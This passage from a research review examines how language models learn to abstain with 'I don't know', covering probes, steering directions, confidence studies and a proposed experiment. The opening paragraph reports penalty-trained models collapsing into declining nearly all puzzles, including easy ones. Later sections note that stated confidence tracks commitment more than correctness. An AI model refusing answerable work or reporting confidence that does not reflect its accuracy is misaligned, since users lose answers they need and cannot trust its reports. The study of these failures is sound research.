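The collapse on the logic puzzles was a failure of training, because a much better policy than refusing everything was within reach. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored 56 points per 100 puzzles even with a penalty of 20. That model also nearly collapsed. About a quarter of the way through training, it was declining 97% of the easy puzzles, but by the end it declined only about 10% of them, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. The model trained with a penalty of 20 never recovered. Early on, the length limit cut off many of its replies, and each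 of those lost at least 10 points, which may have made attempting any puzzle look worse than declining.

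## Does the model learn its own limits, or what a trick question looks like?

A model that abstains selectively after training may have learned to recognize flawed questions, such as one that asks what dose to give a dog without stating its weight. Or it may have learned to tell when its own answer is likely to be wrong. Either skill would make it abstain on the dog question, but only the second would stop it from guessing a real person's birthday when it has never seen the date.

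These explanations predict different results on questions from outside the training data. If the model has learned to recognize flaws, it should abstain more on new flawed questions, but no more than before on sound questions that it can't answer. If it has learned its own limits, it should abstain more on both. Alternatively, the model may simply have become more reluctant to answer anything, in which case it will also decline questions it would have got right. Or it may have learned to spot a quirk of wording in the altered questions, which won't help with flawed questions from another source.

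A model's guesses can be misleading evidence of whether it knows its limits. When "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, even a model that knew its limits perfectly would guess a real person's birthday. Researchers have therefore looked at models' internal workings and confidence as well as their replies.

Models that are better at spotting trick questions aren't always better at recognizing their own limits. When Kirichenko and colleagues compared models on AbstentionBench, the more accurate ones were better at abstaining on school mathematics problems with missing context, but worse at abstaining on questions about events after their training. A model can tell from the question that a number is missing, but not that its own information is out of date.

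### Signs of a missing answer inside the model

Each layer of a language model turns its input text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict something from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, whether or not the model uses it.

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, gave three models questions with passages of text, some of which didn't contain the answer. With an ordinary prompt, the models usually answered anyway. Flan-T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, had an F1 score of only 8% for spotting the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue. When the prompt also included a reply to use if a question had no answer, the score rose to 75%. On questions from Google searches, it rose from 6%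 to 86%. But with this hint, the models' scores on answerable questions fell by an average of 7% to 8%.

Slobodkin and colleagues then trained probes on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using the last layer's activations at the first word of the reply. The probes separated the two groups even when the prompt gave no hint and the model went on to invent an answer. The researchers also reported that a probe trained on one dataset worked on others.

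In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) found weaker transfer with the same kind of probe. They tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four datasets. The probe detected about 87% of the unanswerable questions in the dataset it was trained on, but its recall dropped by an average of 30% on the others. It had evidently learned some features specific to its training dataset.

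A simpler method transferred better. Lavi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones to get a single direction. They then scored each new question by how far its activations lay along that direction. This caught about 83% of unanswerable questions in the original dataset, and its performance fell by only 7% on the other datasets. Adding the direction to a model's activations made it abstain in 96% of cases, while removing the direction pushed it to answer even when the passage lacked the information. The direction also helped identify unanswerable questions in SelfAware, which come without a passage.

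Where the direction transferred badly, it usually still separated the two groups, but the best cut-off score had changed. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) reports something similar for a trained abstention score. On a new dataset, a random unanswerable question still had a 93% chance of scoring higher than a random answerable one (an AUROC of 0.93, where 0.5 is no better than guessing). Performance dropped because the answers were worse and the rule for when to abstain was badly set. A model that abstains too much or too little on new material may therefore still rank questions well by how doubtful they are.

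All of these tests concern flaws in a question or its source text, so they don't show whether the same direction responds to a sound question about a fact the model never learned. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, make a related objection to SelfAware, whose answer key marks "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable however much a model knows about mountains. Seo, Lee and Yeo argue that sorting such questions takes reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge.

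### Interrupting a model that is about to go wrong

With reasoning models, researchers can test whether a model is aware of a flaw partway through its answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 damaged problems from SUM to five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. In one problem, the model has to evaluate an expression containing ⊗, an operation the problem doesn't define.

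Some replies to the damaged problems abstained correctly. Others invented the missing information and gave an answer. A third group kept repeating the same reasoning, often after identifying the flaw, until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

The researchers interrupted the failed replies and asked the model to answer immediately. They interrupted the circular replies at the word "wait" and the others at paragraph breaks. In more than half of the circular replies, the model correctly abstained at one of the interruptions. It also did so in a sizeable share of the replies that had ended in an invented answer, and larger models did so more often. When the researchers asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models usually explained it correctly.

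That last request reveals that the problem is unanswerable. A correct explanation shows that the model can find a flaw after being told there is one, which is easier than noticing it unprompted. Interrupting a model several times also gives it several chances to say "I don't know", so it matters how often the same procedure makes it abstain on sound problems. A later experiment, in which the researchers added a stern instruction not to guess whenever an interrupted model said "I don't know", gives some indication. On sound problems, this lowered the accuracy of three models by 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points, so false alarms did little damage.

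They also trained probes on activations recorded while models reasoned through 2,000 pairs of damaged and intact problems. By the end of the reasoning, most probes could tell the two apart more than 80% of the time. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, which suggests that the probes used more than the wording of the problem. But by then a model may have written that something was missing, and a probe could be detecting that statement.

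Liu and colleagues used the probes to decide when to tell the model that the problem might lack information and not to guess. Each pair of figures in the table compares the unaided model with the monitored one, on SUM and on the word problems in UMWP.

| Model | Abstentions on damaged SUM problems | Accuracy on intact SUM problems | Abstentions on unanswerable UMWP problems | Accuracy on answerable UMWP problems |
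|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% | 31% → 55% | 78% → 77% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% | 48% → 77% | 90% → 90% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% | 50% → 60% | 90% → 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% | 80% → 87% | 94% → 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% | 82% → 93% | 94% → 92% |

The probes were trained on SUM, so the improvement on UMWP is evidence that they transfer from one way of making unanswerable mathematics problems to another. Accuracy on answerable problems hardly changed, so the improvement wasn't due to a general reluctance to answer. These models can evidently detect missing information in mathematics better than their unaided replies suggest, but the experiment doesn't test whether they know which facts they never learned.

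### Abstention and the model's own confidence

The clearest evidence on questions that have a correct answer comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind study. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice with four options. They first made each model answer every question and recorded the probability it gave its chosen option. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option for abstaining, and warned the models that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

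GPT-4o's abstentions mostly followed the confidence it had shown in the first round, though the warning could have led the models to look for trick questions. Confidence had about ten times as much influence as the question's difficulty, its wording and subject, or how easily a search could find relevant information. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

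It still wasn't very good at choosing what to decline. When it had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. With the option to abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. If its answers would otherwise have stayed the same, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right, compared with 69% of those it answered.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between its average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on new questions. Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions with its activations unaltered, 66.5% with the largest shift toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the largest shift toward high confidence.

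It is less clear that this changed the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence examples by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to abstaining, so the direction could represent willingness to answer instead. Gemma attempted nearly three times as many questions when it was boldest as when it was most cautious, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

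In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Each model later saw its answer again and had to decide whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. In the four models that don't write out their reasoning, the probability assigned to the chosen option predicted the decision and correctness about equally well.

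Kumaran also trained probes on the activations of Gemma 4 31B:

| When the probe reads the activations | AUROC for the later decision to abstain | AUROC for whether the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| After the question, before the answer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The model had nearly settled whether to abstain before anyone offered it the choice. That decision depended largely on something that emerged after the model had produced an answer, so features of the question can't fully explain it. But the direction that predicted the decision was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted correctness, so a model could become much more likely to abstain without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

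Kumaran suggests that training may reward signals that control caution without linking them closely to correctness. RLCR, which rewards honest statements of confidence, is meant to create that link. Running the same two-stage test on a model before and after RLCR would show whether it does, or whether the model only learns to state more plausible confidence numbers.

### Hard subjects and odd wording

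A model can also predict its own mistakes without any awareness of what it knows, if some kinds of question are reliably harder than others. Seo, Lee and Yeo tested this with a separate model of 23 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. Its only input was the questions, and it had no access to Llama 3 8B. A classifier then used its output to predict whether Llama would answer each question correctly, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

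The score of 0.83 was for ParaRel, a set of factual questions in which Llama did much better on some subjects than on others. When the researchers tested the small model on subjects it hadn't trained on, its AUROC fell to 0.58. A probe on Llama's own activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70, so its lead over the small model grew from 0.06 on familiar subjects to 0.13 on new ones. Seo and colleagues treat this lead as the contribution of self-knowledge. That is a rough estimate, because the probe and the small model may use overlapping information, but it suggests that much of the probe's original success came from detecting which subjects are hard.

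Training a model to abstain on its past mistakes, as R-Tuning does, could teach the same shortcut. After training on web questions, the R-Tuning model declined to answer most of GSM8K's mathematics problems, so it may have learned to decline unfamiliar kinds of question. The model trained with the ternary reward answered nearly all of those problems, which is much more consistent with having learned its own limits.

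Unanswerable questions can contain cues that give them away. A name such as Eprurg sounds like it comes from a fantasy novel, and a problem that ends in "How?" looks damaged before anyone tries to solve it. In SUM, o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems, while most of the answerable ones kept their original wording, so a model might learn to recognize o3-mini's style. A trainer could guard against this by having o3-mini rewrite the answerable problems too, while keeping them solvable. RefusalBench's mildest alterations serve a similar purpose.

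### Transfer after abstention training

The training experiments had mixed results. Nobody tested the SUM-trained models on SelfAware's answerable questions, and Zhai and colleagues' model declined many general-knowledge questions, both answerable and unanswerable. So the damaged mathematics problems did not simply teach models to recognize their limits in every subject.

*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models on questions whose answers depend on the date, such as who held a post in a particular year. The models' abstention carried over poorly to other datasets. After supervised training on the harder questions, only the 7-billion-parameter model improved on those datasets, and reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work that found similar problems when models learned abstention by imitation.

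Poor transfer could still come from a badly placed threshold, as it did for the internal scores. To check, a tester can rank the new questions by the model's probability of abstaining. If the unanswerable questions still rank highest, the model has kept the skill, and a different threshold would recover much of the lost performance. If the ranking is close to random, the model learned something specific to its training questions.

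Testing whether abstention transfers from invented names to real but obscure ones would be especially informative. Suppose a model has learned to abstain when asked for the capital of Eprurg. A tester could ask it for the mayor of Villavaliente, a small Spanish municipality, and for the capital of Burkina Faso, which is Ouagadougou. A model that abstains whenever a name is unusual might decline both questions. If the model has learned its own limits, it should decline only the question about the mayor, unless it learned the mayor's name in training.

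### An experiment that could separate the explanations

No single result above tests all the predictions on one model, but an experiment that does so is fairly easy to describe:

1. Choose several thousand sound questions and have the starting model answer each one many times. Sort them by how often it is right, and keep them out of all later training.
2. Train one copy of the model on other sound questions only. Train another copy on the same questions plus unanswerable ones made by two methods, such as deleting information and inventing names.
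3. Test both copies on the sorted questions and on matched pairs made by a different method, such as adding a contradiction.

The copy trained only on sound questions shows how much ordinary training changes abstention. It also helps to update the sorting, because a model may learn or forget some answers along the way. Compared with that copy, the one trained on unanswerable questions should change as follows:

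| Test questions | If it recognizes flaws | If it knows its own limits | If it is more reluctant in general | If it relies on cues in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, made by a new method | More abstention | More abstention | More abstention | No change |
| Intact versions that it could already solve | No change | No change | More abstention | No change |
| Sound, but it almost never gets them right | No change | More abstention | More abstention | No change |
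| Sound, and it almost always gets them right | No change | No change | More abstention | No change |

Both explanations are probably partly right, and the size of each change would show how much each contributes. With 400 questions in each row, a tester could measure an abstention rate to within about five percentage points. The test should also include ordinary requests, such as drafting a letter, and harmful ones, to check whether abstention training affects helpfulness or safety refusals.

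If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the third row might show no change even if the model can recognize which facts it hasn't learned. Another pair of copies should therefore train with an error penalty. If only the penalized copies abstain on facts they haven't learned, the unpenalized copies may have the same ability but no incentive to use it. Measuring the probability the unpenalized copies assign to their answers would help settle this.

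Sorting questions by the model's past success doesn't remove the problem that Seo and colleagues found, because the questions a model gets wrong may come mostly from a few hard subjects. A researcher could avoid this by inventing 2,000 people with ordinary names and writing a short biography of each, giving the birthdays of a random 1,000 and only the occupations of the rest. The model would study all the biographies, then go through abstention training that didn't mention these people. Every name would be familiar, and nothing in a question would show whether the model had seen the birthday. If the model gave the birthdays it had read and abstained on the others, it could only be responding to what it had learned.
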